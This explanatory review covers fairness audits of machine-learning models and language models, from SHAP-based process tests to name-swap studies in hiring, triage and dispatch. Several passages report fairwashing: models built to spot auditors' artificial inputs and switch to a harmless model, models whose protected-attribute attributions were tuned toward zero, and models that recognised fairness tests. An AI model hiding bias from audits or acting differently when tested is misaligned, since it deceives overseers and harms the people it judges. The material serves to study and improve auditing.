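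The researchers tested this on eight real datasets and a synthetic one. For each, they built one small neural network that ought to pass and one that ought to fail. The network that ought to pass was given only features weakly correlated with the protected attribute, below 0.10 in most cases. For the one that ought to fail, they checked that the protected attribute itself pushed the two groups' decisions in opposite directions. In the table, the selection gap is the gap in demographic parity, and the odds gap is the average of the gaps in true and false positive rates. The researchers set a limit of 0.10 for both. All figures are averages over ten runs.

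| Dataset (attribute) | Built fair: p-value | Selection gap | Odds gap | Built unfair: p-value | Selection gap | Odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (sex) | 0.943 | 0.079 | 0.019 | 0.012 | 0.180 | 0.089 |
| Dutch (sex) | 1.000 | 0.140 | 0.051 | 0.000 | 0.355 | 0.167 |
| LSAT (race) | 0.990 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.267 | 0.319 |
| COMPAS (race) | 1.000 | 0.182 | 0.149 | 0.001 | 0.367 | 0.326 |
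| German (sex) | 0.525 | 0.047 | 0.069 | 0.000 | 0.117 | 0.093 |
| KDD (sex) | 1.000 | 0.018 | 0.012 | 0.000 | 0.104 | 0.202 |
| Bank (marital status) | 0.994 | 0.013 | 0.018 | 0.001 | 0.150 | 0.163 |
| Default (sex) | 0.993 | 0.022 | 0.014 | 0.000 | 0.126 | 0.100 |
| Synthetic | 1.000 | 0.015 | 0.119 | 0.000 | 0.251 | 0.126 |

The test sorted all 18 networks as intended. The process and outcome measures usually agreed, but there were exceptions. On the Dutch census data, the network built to be fair scored a perfect 1.000 on process but selected men and women at rates 14 percentage points apart. The COMPAS network, which used only three features, also scored 1.000 on process but failed every outcome measure. This can happen because features that are each only weakly linked to sex or race still differ slightly between groups, and these differences add up. The network applies the same logic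 to similar men and women, but more men have the features that make selection likelier.

The reverse case, an unfair process with an odds gap just inside the limit, appears on German as well as on Adult. No network failed on process while passing demographic parity, but the researchers had more or less ruled that combination out in advance, so its absence is little evidence that equal selection protects people from unfair reasons. On four datasets they resampled the data until the gap in outcomes exceeded 0.10, and on COMPAS and LSAT they rewarded the network during training for widening its selection gap. Their experiment separates fair process from equal error rates and equal selection, but it doesn't test equal accuracy, because they report accuracy only for everyone together.

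### How far to trust the p-value

A p-value mixes up two things, the size of a difference and the amount of data. With very few pairs, the test did not reliably flag the networks that Wang and colleagues had built to be unfair, and it settled down only as the number grew. They chose 100 pairs as a compromise with computing time. A large bank that tested 10,000 pairs could get a tiny p-value for a trivial difference, while a small charity with 20 pairs could miss a serious one. In both cases, a result above 0.05 means only that the test did not find a difference. The MMD itself, with a margin of error, would be more informative. (For a fixed number of pairs the p-value does track severity. The researchers gradually raised the weight that a simple model placed on the protected attribute, and the p-value fell on every dataset.)

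The p-values of 1.000 are odd, too. If two sets of explanations came from the same source, the p-value would be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A value near 1 means that the real sets are closer together than almost any random split. This is probably because each person has a close match in the other set, and a shuffle often puts both on the same side, which pushes the random sets apart. The test is therefore lenient, because a model's explanations have to differ by more than they should before the p-value drops below 0.05. Swapping people only within their pairs would be stricter. This leniency also casts some doubt on the finding that the ordinary COMPAS network has no significant difference in its logic. Its p-value was 0.619, far above the cut-off but also far below the 1.000 of the network without racial information.

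Poor matches cause the opposite error. Because the German dataset has only 200 people in its test set, many "similar" pairs weren't very similar, and the network built to be fair scored 0.525. When the researchers looked for pairs among all 1,000 people, the same kind of network scored 0.708. They recommend choosing pairs from at least 1,000 records.

The networks built to be fair were also easy cases for the test. A model that is never given a person's sex, or anything closely related to it, will almost automatically produce similar attributions for people with similar records. When such a model passes, this shows that the test can identify the absence of direct discrimination, but auditors worry about subtler cases. The lender that scored everyone by postcode in order to turn away Black applicants would do well on this test if both people in each pair lived in the same postcode, because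 it would apply exactly the same rule to neighbours of different races.

Wang and colleagues found that SHAP and two other attribution methods gave almost identical results. This agreement offers limited support because they compared the methods on logistic regression, a simple weighted sum of the features, where all three reduce to nearly the same formula. The methods can disagree much more on neural networks.

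The method may be most useful for diagnosis, because running the comparison one feature at a time shows where the logic differs. On the Adult dataset, it flagged "sex" in every run, along with "relationship", a feature whose values include "husband" and "wife". Deleting only the "sex" column would have left "relationship" in the data.

### Why a clean explanation is not proof

In their survey of fair explanations, Popoola and Sheppard express the idea behind this test, and several others, as a single condition. Let $E(X)$ be the explanation of a model's decision about a person, $X_{\text{rel}}$ the person's features that are relevant to the task, and $A$ the person's group. Explanations are fair if

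$$P\big(E(X) \in \cdot \mid X_{\text{rel}} = x, A = a\big) = P\big(E(X) \in \cdot \mid X_{\text{rel}} = x, A = b\big)$$

for every $x$ and any two groups $a$ and $b$, where the dot stands for any set of possible explanations. Among people with the same relevant features, in other words, explanations should have the same distribution in every group.

Wang and colleagues approximate this with pairs of people who are similar rather than the same. In 2025, Germino and colleagues instead switched the recorded group of a single person and added up the changes in the attributions. This avoids poor matches but leaves the rest of the record unchanged, including things that the person's sex or race may have influenced.

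Whether a model meets the condition depends heavily on which features $X_{\text{rel}}$ includes. It excludes the protected attribute and its proxies, but someone has to decide what counts as a proxy, and data cannot settle that. If a career break is relevant to a job, a hiring model that counts it equally against men and women meets the condition. If it is a proxy for sex, it is excluded from $X_{\text{rel}}$ and the same model fails, because career breaks will appear more often in the explanations for women than in those for otherwise comparable men.

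Popoola and Sheppard also argue that after-the-fact explanations are "structurally incapable" of certifying a fair process when the explanation method uses only a model's inputs and outputs. Someone with an unfair model could build a second model that matches it on real applicants but matches a fair model on whatever inputs the auditor tries. The auditor's tool would then produce the same explanations as it would for the fair model.

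The argument depends on auditors' test inputs differing from the applications people submit. An auditor who could feed the live system a random sample of real applications, without the system being able to tell, would remove much of that difference. So the proof is better read as a warning about access than as a reason to give up on explanations, and Popoola and Sheppard agree that audits can be useful in practice. Better access would not answer their further argument that the fairness of a process depends partly on what would have happened to the same person in another group. The data show each person in only one group, so any answer has to rest on assumptions about what else would have been different.

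Fairwashing is presenting an unfair model through explanations that make it look fair. Popoola and Sheppard describe a 2020 experiment in which Slack and colleagues kept SHAP and LIME, another popular attribution method, from detecting bias in models of income and reoffending. Both tools test a model on artificial inputs that differ from real people's records, so a system can recognise these inputs and switch to a harmless model.

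Wang and colleagues discuss a related result, also from 2020, in which Dimanov and colleagues adjusted trained models until the attribution for the protected attribute was close to zero. The models were still unfair by demographic parity, equal opportunity (which compares only true positive rates) and equalised odds. A low attribution score for "sex" is therefore weak evidence that sex makes no difference.

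An explanation can hide unfair reasoning even when nobody intends it to. When two features are correlated, as race and postcode often are, SHAP can split the credit between them, and the explanation may then show modest weights on several innocent-looking features. The choice of tool also matters. Using reoffending data, Popoola and Sheppard measured how much explanations changed after small changes to the input. With SHAP alone they found no difference between the groups (p = 0.96), but after averaging SHAP with LIME they found a strong one (p = 0.002), which an auditor using only SHAP would have missed.

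Popoola and Sheppard count language models that write out their reasons as an open problem for the field, because the written reasons may have little to do with the computation that produced the answer. Methods like maximum mean discrepancy on SHAP scores compare lists of numbers, so they do not apply directly to prose.

### Explanations that fit some groups worse

An audit can also wrongly flag a model as unfair, because an explanation may describe the model less accurately for one group than for another. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, studied explanations that use a simple model, such as a short set of rules or a weighted sum, to copy a complicated model's answers. People then read the simple model to understand the complicated one. The simple model's fidelity is how closely its answers match the original's, for example the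 share of cases on which the two agree.

Balagopalan and colleagues measured fidelity by sex or race on data about income, bar exams, deaths in intensive care and reoffending, using two kinds of complicated model and four explanation methods. The fidelity gap between groups reached 7%, and fidelity for disadvantaged groups was up to 21% below the overall average. Rebalancing the groups while training the copy narrowed the gaps in some settings but did not remove them. In a simulation of people using such explanations to make decisions, larger fidelity gaps could make the accuracy of those decisions less equal between groups.

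They also proved a simple result about what the copy does to a fairness check. Write the copy's answer as the original's answer plus an error, $E(x) = B(x) + \varepsilon(x)$, and take averages within each group. The difference between the selection gap in the copy and the selection gap in the original is then

$$\text{gap}_E - \text{gap}_B = \bar{\varepsilon}_1 - \bar{\varepsilon}_0,$$

where $\bar{\varepsilon}_1$ and $\bar{\varepsilon}_0$ are the average errors in the two groups. What matters here is the direction of the errors, so equal fidelity is not enough. Suppose the original approves 60% of men and 40% of women, and the copy agrees with it on 90% of each. If all the copy's mistakes about men are wrongful rejections and all its mistakes about women are wrongful approvals, it approves 50% of both. A model with a gap of 20 points would look perfectly even-handed through an explanation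 that was equally faithful to men and women. This is the same trap as equal accuracy with opposite kinds of error, one level up.

*Fairness and Explainability* treats a gap in explanation quality between groups as a sign that the model is unfair. It measures quality by hiding the feature that an explanation ranks highest and checking how much the model's accuracy falls. A model can score badly on this measure even after being trained for fair outcomes. But the measure can't distinguish a biased model from a poor explanation. The explanation method may do worse on a group that is small or unusually varied. The model may also rely on one strong feature in one group and several weaker ones in the other, which isn't necessarily unjust. A gap is therefore a good reason to investigate the model, but not enough to conclude that it is unfair.

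### Controlling the reasons during training

One response to these problems is to control a model's reasons while it learns, instead of trying to reconstruct them afterwards. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation*, propose a way of doing this with integrated gradients, an attribution method that explains a prediction by comparing it with the prediction for some reference case. They explain each person's prediction twice. If the groups are men and women, they compare the person once with the average man who had the same true outcome, and once with the average woman who did. During training, the model pays a penalty if the two explanations differ:

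$$\text{loss} = \text{prediction error} + \lambda_1 \times \text{difference in explanations} + \lambda_2 \times \text{gap in outcomes}.$$

The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how much each kind of fairness counts.

A model that is just a weighted sum shows what the penalty does. The attribution for feature $j$ is the feature's weight times the person's distance from the reference case, $w_j(x_j - b_j)$. Before any rescaling, the two explanations therefore differ by

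$$w_j\,(b_j^{\text{men}} - b_j^{\text{women}}),$$

and the person has dropped out of the formula. The penalty discourages the model from relying on any feature whose average differs between men and women with the same outcome. This is a different idea of a fair process from Wang and colleagues'. A weighted sum that never sees sex applies the same weights to everybody, so similar men and women always meet the same logic, but it would still incur a penalty here for using working hours if men and women with the same outcome tend to work different hours.

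The results include some of the most direct evidence that models with the same scores can differ in the explanations for their predictions. On COMPAS data, five training methods produced models with the same overall F1 (0.967) and the same equalised-odds gap (0.023). The difference in explanations was 0.034 for the model trained with the penalty and between 0.163 and 0.193 for the other four. On the other three datasets, the penalty cut the difference by roughly two thirds with little change in F1. Across 140 training runs on all four datasets, the equalised-odds gap accounted for only about 6% of the variation in the difference in explanations.

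The size of the improvement is uncertain, although the ranking of the methods may well hold. The method's training objective includes the measure on which it scores best. An F1 of 0.967 is also implausibly high for COMPAS, where Wang and colleagues' networks were right about 68% of the time, so the inputs may have revealed the answer or the task may have been different. In a second experiment on the same data, the difference in explanations was only 0.030 before any penalty was applied, which is smaller than the first experiment achieved with a penalty.

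Training on explanations also carries a risk, because a penalty on explanations might make a model look consistent without being so. Dimanov and colleagues had used additional training to lower an attribution, and their models stayed unfair. Wang and colleagues adapted the technique as a remedy, but applied it to every feature their test had flagged, including proxies such as "relationship". The gaps in outcomes shrank as well, which is some reassurance that the models had really changed. Accuracy fell by an average of 1.8 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for deleting the flagged features and retraining from scratch.

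A constraint during training helps developers most, because they can see inside the model and know what they optimised. A regulator or a rejected applicant still has to trust them. For high-stakes decisions, the survey by Popoola and Sheppard points to the more drastic option of using a model simple enough to read, such as a points-based scorecard. Anyone with a copy can check that it gives men and women the same points for the same answers. People can still disagree about whether a career break should lose an applicant five points, but they can see which rule the model uses.

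## Can a language model serve groups equally well and still stereotype them?

A language model has no readable points table, so people notice its associations instead, such as a closer link between "nurse" and "she" than between "nurse" and "he". In the early 2020s, many researchers assumed that weakening these links would also make a model work better for the people concerned. Cabello and colleagues argued in 2023 that it doesn't necessarily do so, because stereotypes concern the words used about a group, whereas equal performance depends on how well the model handles text written by the group's members.

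### A correction that helps nobody

Imagine a country with four regions, where people post one-word messages and a model labels each message positive, negative or neutral. The language has seven words. Three are ordinary, say "awful", "great" and "okay". The other four each refer to people from one region and are always meant as insults. Northerners insult easterners, easterners insult westerners, westerners insult southerners, and southerners insult northerners.

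| Messages from | "northern" | "eastern" | "western" | "southern" | "awful" | "great" | "okay" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 0 | 25% | 0 | 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| East | 0 | 0 | 25% | 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| West | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| South | 25% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% |

A model trained on these messages learns that all four regional words are negative, so it becomes prejudiced against all four regions. But people also use the words negatively, so the model's accuracy is 100% in every region.

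Suppose its makers now want to be fairer to northerners, and break the link between "northern" and the negative label. Northerners gain nothing, because they never use the word. Southerners use it in a quarter of their messages, which the model can no longer read. If it picks one of the three labels at random, it gets a third of those messages right, and accuracy for southerners falls from 100% to about 83%. (The damage depends on how the model guesses. Half of all messages are negative, so a model that fell back on the commonest label would still be right about the southerners' insults.)

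The correction would help northerners as users only if they used "northern" more often than other people, or in a different sense. Cabello and colleagues call this the in-group affinity assumption and give examples of the opposite. On Chinese social media, the names of male pop stars are among the best clues that a writer is a young woman. Democrats on Twitter mentioned Trump and the Republican Party more often than Republicans did. The main exception is reclaimed slurs, which group members use among themselves in a different sense. But examples can't show how often the assumption fails, and it probably holds for some everyday words. For example, women who wear hijabs presumably write about hijabs more than other people do.

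### Thirteen models from the BERT era

Cabello and colleagues then compared association bias with performance gaps in 13 models of the BERT generation. One of their association measures uses sentences like "[blank] is a chef". It records how much likelier the model becomes to fill the blank with "he" or "she" once it can see the job:

$$a(t) = \log \frac{P(\text{blank} = t \mid \text{job shown})}{P(\text{blank} = t \mid \text{job hidden})}, \qquad \text{bias} = a(\text{he}) - a(\text{she}).$$

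If showing "chef" raises the probability of "he" from 40% to 60% and lowers that of "she" from 30% to 15%, the two associations are 0.41 and −0.69, and the bias is 1.10 towards "he". The researchers averaged this bias over 60 occupations, half stereotypically male and half stereotypically female. Two other measures compared the models' internal vectors for the same words, much like the cosine test for "man" and "doctor".

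The performance test was a fill-in-the-blank task that people had also taken. A model does well for women if its first choice of word matches the women's answers. Another version of the score gives half credit if the person's word was the model's second choice, a third if it was the third choice, and so on.

RoBERTa-base, a model from 2019, is the clearest example. Its bias score on the "he" and "she" measure was −2.32, a strong tilt towards "she" and the fourth largest in magnitude among the 13 models. But its performance gap was the smallest of all when scoring allowed partial credit (0.06) and the second smallest on exact matches (0.14, where the largest was 1.63). Its bias was not statistically significant on the two vector measures, so whether RoBERTa-base counts as biased depends on the test.

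Cabello and colleagues conclude that association bias and performance gaps are uncorrelated, which is a strong claim for the evidence they had. They reported only the sign of each correlation, but the sizes can be calculated from their published scores. Ignoring the direction of the bias, five of the six pairings of a bias measure with a performance gap have correlations close to zero, between −0.15 and 0.19. The sixth is about 0.6, which supports the older view that more biased models have larger gaps. That may be luck, since one pairing in six can easily stand out. But with 13 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.55 to be distinguishable from chance, so this test could have missed a moderate link.

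The bias measures often disagree about which models are biased. The average over 60 jobs can also hide a stereotype, because a model that tied "he" to the male jobs and "she" to the female jobs equally strongly would score about zero. The thought experiment proves that stereotypes and performance gaps can occur separately, but these problems make the 13 models weak evidence about how often they do.

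### Looking for a stereotype inside the model

Developers have since trained chatbots extensively to avoid discriminatory output, which makes it harder to tell whether a stereotype is gone or just no longer appears in the output. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) looked for a stereotype inside two versions of Google's Gemma 2 and one of Meta's Llama 3, all small models from 2024.

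They gave each model sentences in which the writer sounded like an expert, and others in which the writer sounded like a beginner, and recorded the numbers in one of the network's middle layers. Subtracting the beginners' average from the experts' average gives a vector $\mathbf{e}$ that points from "beginner" to "expert". Any later prompt then gets an expertise score,

$$E = \mathbf{h} \cdot \frac{\mathbf{e}}{\lVert \mathbf{e} \rVert},$$

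where $\mathbf{h}$ is the state of that layer at the end of the prompt. The higher the score, the further the model's state lies in the expert direction.

The researchers asked the models 2,000 work questions, 100 for each of 20 occupations, and added remarks such as "For reference, I'm a woman". The expertise score varied sensibly with relevant facts. It was higher for users who worked in the field, for adults than for children and, in two of the three models, for graduates than for people who never went to college. But it also varied with facts that have no bearing on competence. The smaller Gemma model gave White and Black users higher scores than Hispanic and Asian users. The larger one gave higher scores to Black, Hispanic and low-income users, and considerably lower scores to White men. These patterns are not the familiar stereotypes, and they differ even between two models from the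 same company.

The answers themselves showed little of this. Fuentes and Mueller reasoned that a model would write more complex prose for an expert, so they measured the answers' reading level with standard formulas based on sentence length and word difficulty. Reading level hardly changed with race or sex, but richer users got more complex answers in most occupations.

To test whether the expertise vector has any influence, the researchers added it to the model's internal state, or subtracted it, as the model ran. Adding it made the answers more complex and subtracting it made them simpler. The researchers also tried this on 111 résumés for an IT job, giving each one names that signalled different races and sexes. The table shows the share of candidates each model would hire.

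| Model | Pushed towards "beginner" | No push | Pushed towards "expert" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 24.8% | 49.6% | 74.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.7% | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.2% | 95.3% | 98.9% |

So the vector can change decisions, but the differences between groups may not be large enough to do so. In the reading-level experiments, the push was five to ten times the distance between expert and beginner, and a remark about the user's sex presumably moves the model much less. The hiring results also offer less support than Fuentes and Mueller suggest. They write that the internal signals differed between groups even though hiring rates did not, but their detailed figures show no significant difference in either. In Llama-3-8B, rejected candidates often had higher expertise scores than accepted ones, so the vector may not represent competence there at all. The evidence for a hidden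 difference comes from the work questions.

### Stereotypes that direct questions miss

An indirect question can also bring out a stereotype that a model rejects when someone states it openly. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Bai and colleagues, in which models such as GPT-4 largely refused to agree with stereotypical statements and showed little bias on standard tests, but showed significant bias on indirect ones. The bias was worst for race, and larger models tended to have more of it. Those models are old now, but newer ones show the same pattern. In *ImplicitBBQ* (2026), all eight open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, were more biased when an ambiguous question hinted at a person's group through typical characteristics than when it named the group.

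Some indirect tests are hard to interpret. *The Hidden Bias* (2025) compares how models answered a political questionnaire when playing a speaker of a particular language, such as German, with how they answered it in that language. Gemini-2.0-flash showed almost no stereotypes about speakers of different languages in the role-play, but its answers outside the role-play shifted significantly with the language of the questionnaire. This shift may reflect a hidden stereotype, or only differences between the political opinions in the model's training text in each language.

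### What happens when models make decisions

For a job applicant, it matters more whether a stereotype affects the decision. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AgentFairBench* for hiring, lending and medical triage (deciding how urgently patients need care). They wrote profiles with no demographic information and gave each one six different names in turn, signalling a White, Black or Hispanic man or woman. A model then decided whether to advance the candidate, approve the loan or escalate the case, and gave a score. In some conditions it decided directly, and in others they prompted it to reason step by step, simulate a debate between an advocate and a sceptic, or say whether it needed more information.

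They collected 7,909 decisions from three of Anthropic's Claude models (Haiku, Sonnet and Fable) and Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B. Of the 34 combinations of model, domain and condition, four showed a consistent difference between groups after correction for the number of tests. All four were in hiring, with none in lending or triage, and in each one candidates with White men's names scored lowest, by 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100. In the most lopsided case, Sonnet advanced 50.0% of candidates with White men's names and 64.6% of those with Black women's names. The design was good at detecting large effects, but with 24 hiring profiles it would detect a moderate shift, half the normal variation between runs, only about two times in three.

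An earlier draft of the same work had reported substantial bias. The researchers had taken the distance between the highest and lowest of the six groups' scores, and compared it with the distance between two runs of the same profile. The first distance was about 2.4 times the second. But the range of six random numbers is wider than the range of two even when nothing is going on. For normally distributed noise,

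$$\frac{\text{expected range of 6}}{\text{expected range of 2}} = \frac{2.534}{1.128} \approx 2.25,$$

so almost all of the apparent bias was an arithmetical mistake. They published the correction as one of their main results.

*AgentFairBench* starts from the idea that a model might give even-handed answers about groups but still treat them differently when it acts, which Morla and colleagues call masking. They did not find masking, but their data could hardly have shown it, because they recorded only decisions and scores, with no reasoning or other text to compare the decisions with. Each "agent" was also just a single call to a model, with no tools or multi-step tasks.

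*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) used the same profiles in a much larger test of newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The study made 40,726 requests, and its main test was fixed in advance. It found no statistically significant difference in any of its 36 planned comparisons between groups after correcting for multiple comparisons. Profiles with Black names scored 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale than those with White names, and shortlisting rates differed by 0.2 percentage points, within the margin of error.

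Models may produce such results because they recognise the test. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models one profile under four names, side by side. When they later asked what the request was for, 89% of the answers described a fairness or bias test. The models also ranked all four candidates equal every time. But they did the same when the candidates differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties may have occurred just because the profiles were otherwise identical.

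The researchers therefore also hid the comparison among candidates of varying quality. Only 2% of the models' answers then mentioned a fairness test, and the models still showed no detectable penalty for Black names. In hiring, the data rule out a penalty of more than about a twentieth of a place in a ranking of four. The lending and triage data are too imprecise to rule out a penalty of that size. Being listed first improved a candidate's rank by about a tenth of a place, an effect at least as large as any effect of race or sex.

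Bare profiles may still be too easy a test. Morla and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Karvonen and Marks in which instructions not to discriminate worked in simple hiring prompts but failed once the prompts included realistic detail.

### Bias where the answer isn't obvious

The cases in a test matter as much as the prompt. For *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote two versions of each of 15 emergency calls. In one pair, a man leaves a bag at a subway station, and in the second version he also wears Islamic dress. Other pairs changed a person's sex or described a suspect as a Black man in one version. Eleven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, gave each call one of five priority levels, from "no police needed" to the most urgent response. Each model classified every version 30 times in English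 and 30 times in Mandarin, for a total of 19,800 classifications.

In the six calls that described violence in progress, such as a stabbing or a hostage-taking, changing the person moved the priority by an average of 0.015 levels, which is practically nothing. In the other nine, which included loitering, a stolen bicycle and someone walking home with a stranger behind them, the average was 0.207 levels. All 34 combinations of model, call and language with a shift of half a level or more came from those nine calls.

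Some of the 0.207 may be noise. It averages the size of shifts regardless of direction, so random variation raises it instead of cancelling out, and borderline calls probably vary more from run to run. But several effects were too consistent to be noise. In English, for example, Islamic dress or a Muslim name raised the priority of the abandoned bag in nine of the eleven models, and the average increase across all eleven was 0.39 levels.

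The shifts in priority often went in a surprising direction. In calls about a man with a backpack who had stood near a monument for half an hour, signs that he was Muslim lowered the priority, by 1.67 levels with Claude in English. Describing the stranger on the walk home as a Black man also lowered it, by 0.22 levels on average in English. Guey and colleagues suggest that safety training may have overcorrected, though they can't confirm this from their data. Calls about a woman being followed got higher priority than calls about a man being followed. In Mandarin, average shifts for sex were about twice as large as in English, and average shifts for race were about half as large.

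Clear-cut cases can hide a model's bias. Suppose a model estimates a call's urgency on a continuous scale and reports the nearest whole level, and a mention of someone's religion adds 0.2 to the estimate. For a stabbing, the mention moves the estimate from 4.0 to 4.2, and the model still reports level 4. For an abandoned bag, it moves the estimate from 2.4 to 2.6, and the reported level rises from 2 to 3. The results in *ImplicitBBQ* fit this pattern. The median extra bias from indirect hints was 0.25 on the benchmark's scale when the question was ambiguous, and 0.08 when the context settled the answer.

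This is a problem for anyone who relies on performance parity. Measuring accuracy requires cases with a known right answer, and people agree most easily on the answer when the case is clear. A test set built from clear cases leaves out many of the cases in which a stereotype could change the decision.

### Swapping the patient

Emergency departments provide the best example of a model that performs fairly by one measure and behaves unfairly by another. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) took records of real visits to a Boston hospital, gave the patients invented names, and made a second version of each case with the sex and name changed. Five models rated the urgency of the cases in 9,346 such pairs.

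DeepSeek-V3.1 gave the female and male versions of a patient different urgency ratings in 12.0% of pairs. In those pairs, it rated the woman as less urgent 2.15 times as often as the man. For chest pain, it rated the woman as less urgent in 91 pairs and the man in 10. But the model was almost equally well calibrated for both sexes. Among patients with the same urgency rating, the share the hospital later admitted differed between women and men by at most 1.3 percentage points.

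The arithmetic shows how both can be true. Of roughly 1,120 pairs with different ratings, the woman lost out in about 765 and the man in about 355. The difference comes to some 410 pairs, or 4.4% of the total, which is too few to disturb the averages much. (The calibration figures also seem to include the altered records. If so, the same patients appear once as women and once as men, and similar admission rates are less of an achievement.)

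The imbalance is more informative than the 12% figure. When Young and Matthews removed name, age and sex from the prompt, the two versions of a case should have been almost identical, but DeepSeek still rated them differently in 11.9% of pairs. Most of the changed ratings are therefore probably random. But randomness should affect men and women alike, so it is unlikely to explain the imbalance, which disappeared completely without those details.

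*Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) doesn't check for this. It relies on turning off random sampling to ensure that any change comes from the altered phrase. But Morla and colleagues found that this isn't enough. With sampling off, three identical requests still produced two different decisions.

More reasoning does not reliably reduce bias. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a reduction in only some cases. In the triage study, asking for step-by-step reasoning made four of the five models change their ratings more often, and all five agreed less with the hospital's triage.

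A later study by the same researchers, *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026), had very different results. They gave 17 models descriptions of patients in pain, varying race and sex by either stating them or implying them with a name. In 1,386 comparisons with a White man in the same condition, no difference was significant after correction. Pain ratings never differed by more than one point out of ten. The results for strong painkillers are less certain, and one part of the study could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points.

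This fits poorly with the idea that ambiguity encourages bias. Pain has no objective test, and the models disagreed widely about treatment, recommending the high opioid dose for the same White man in anywhere from 6% to 93% of responses. GPT-2 and GPT-3 had treated groups differently on an earlier version of this task, so newer training may have removed the bias. But Young and Matthews cite two other recent medical audits that still find effects. In one, adding a patient's demographic details changed 20.3% of answers to exam-style questions. In the other, homelessness and psychiatric history led to harmful changes in priority, but race did not. For this reason, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) treats correct answers, stable answers and unstereotyped explanations as separate properties that each need their own test.

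### Swapping the applicant

Results from hiring studies conflict just as much. The name-swap test by Gao and colleagues also covered sex and found the same reversal as for race. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 percentage points, while ten of the twelve newer models favoured women by 0.18 to 5.80 points. The models that favoured Black names also tended to favour women, which suggests a common cause in their training.

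*Can AI Judge You?* (2026) reviews a large 2025 experiment that found higher scores for women's names but lower scores for Black men's names. It also covers work from India. One study there found that models shortlisted people with dominant-caste names more often. Another changed the names in interview transcripts to signal different castes, sexes and regions, and detected no effect.

These studies used different models, prompts and names, so they don't necessarily contradict one another. Names also suggest more than race. Morla and colleagues found that people and models could identify the intended race from every name, but that the names also suggested social class. Two of the models they tested classified most of the Hispanic names as belonging to immigrants. When a name changes a decision, the reason could be the race, class or immigrant status it suggests.

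### Does a hidden association matter?

If a model treats everyone alike, stereotyped associations in its vectors may not matter. A model needs some representation of a stereotype to recognise one, for example when it moderates comments or explains why a joke is offensive. The associations may also mostly reflect how people write. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* explains that word co-occurrence statistics are enough to reproduce the associations that psychologists find in people. In people, too, such associations correlate only weakly with the views they express. Cabello and colleagues accept that biases are not always harmful.

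On this view, only a change in what the model does counts as unfair, and several of the newest tests give little cause for concern. In hiring and pain treatment, which researchers have studied most, current models show small differences between groups or none, and some of the differences favour the groups that people expected the models to harm.

However, nobody can test everything a model does. The dispatch models looked perfectly fair on stabbings, and someone who had tested only those would have wrongly concluded that the models were fair on abandoned bags too. Fuentes and Mueller add that later training or a hostile prompt could, in theory, make a model show a hidden bias. This has happened with other behaviour that developers had trained models to avoid, though Fuentes and Mueller's own experiments don't show it for bias.

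A model's behaviour also includes the text it writes. Reference letters that praise a woman for her warmth and a man for his leadership can do harm even if no score changes. Cabello and colleagues recommend reducing association bias to prevent stereotyped text and poor inferences, and working on performance gaps directly.

It therefore seems right to judge a model by its behaviour and use its hidden associations to decide what to test. If a model's internal estimate of a user's competence varies with the user's income, the next step is to change the income in many borderline requests and see whether the advice gets worse.

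## Does a fairer model have to be less accurate?

A team that finds an unfair gap can usually narrow it, but many developers expect to pay for this in accuracy. The argument for a cost is short. Suppose a team finds the most accurate model in some large collection $\mathcal{F}$, and then searches again among only those models that meet a fairness rule. The second search covers part of the same ground, so it can't find anything better:

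$$\max_{f \in \mathcal{F}_{\text{fair}}} \text{accuracy}(f) \;\le\; \max_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \text{accuracy}(f).$$

For the same reason, the tallest person on a street can't be taller than the tallest person in town.

In this invented example, a bank knows exactly how likely each of 200 loan applicants is to repay.

| Chance of repaying | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40 | 40 |
| 80% | 10 | 0 |
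| 60% | 10 | 0 |
| 40% | 0 | 10 |
| 20% | 0 | 10 |
| 10% | 40 | 40 |

The bank will make the most correct decisions if it lends to everyone whose chance of repaying is above 50%. It then lends to 60 people in group A and 40 in group B, and can expect to judge 86 people in each group correctly. To equalise the selection rates, it could raise the cut-off to 70% for group A and lower it to 30% for group B. Ten people in A with a 60% chance lose their loans, ten people in B with a 40% chance get one, and the bank lends to 50 people in each group. It can now expect to judge 8 of the 20 people whose decisions changed correctly, down from 12, so accuracy falls from 86% to 84%.

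If a person has probability $p$ of having the predicted outcome, reversing the most accurate decision about them lowers the expected number of correct decisions by $|2p-1|$. The loss is therefore smallest for people whose probability is near 50%.

As a matter of logic, the best fair model cannot be more accurate than the best model overall. But this assumes that the data and the measure of accuracy stay the same. In practice, the data may be wrong and the current model may be far from the best. The inequality also does not show how much accuracy is lost, and the loss can be zero.

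### When the records are wrong

Suppose the bank's records miss some repayments by people in group B, and the ten applicants listed at 40% really have a 60% chance of repaying. Equalising the selection rates still lowers measured accuracy from 86% to 84%, but real accuracy stays at 85% because the better decisions about group B make up for the worse ones about group A. If the bank lowered only group B's cut-off, real accuracy would rise to 86% while measured accuracy fell to 85%.

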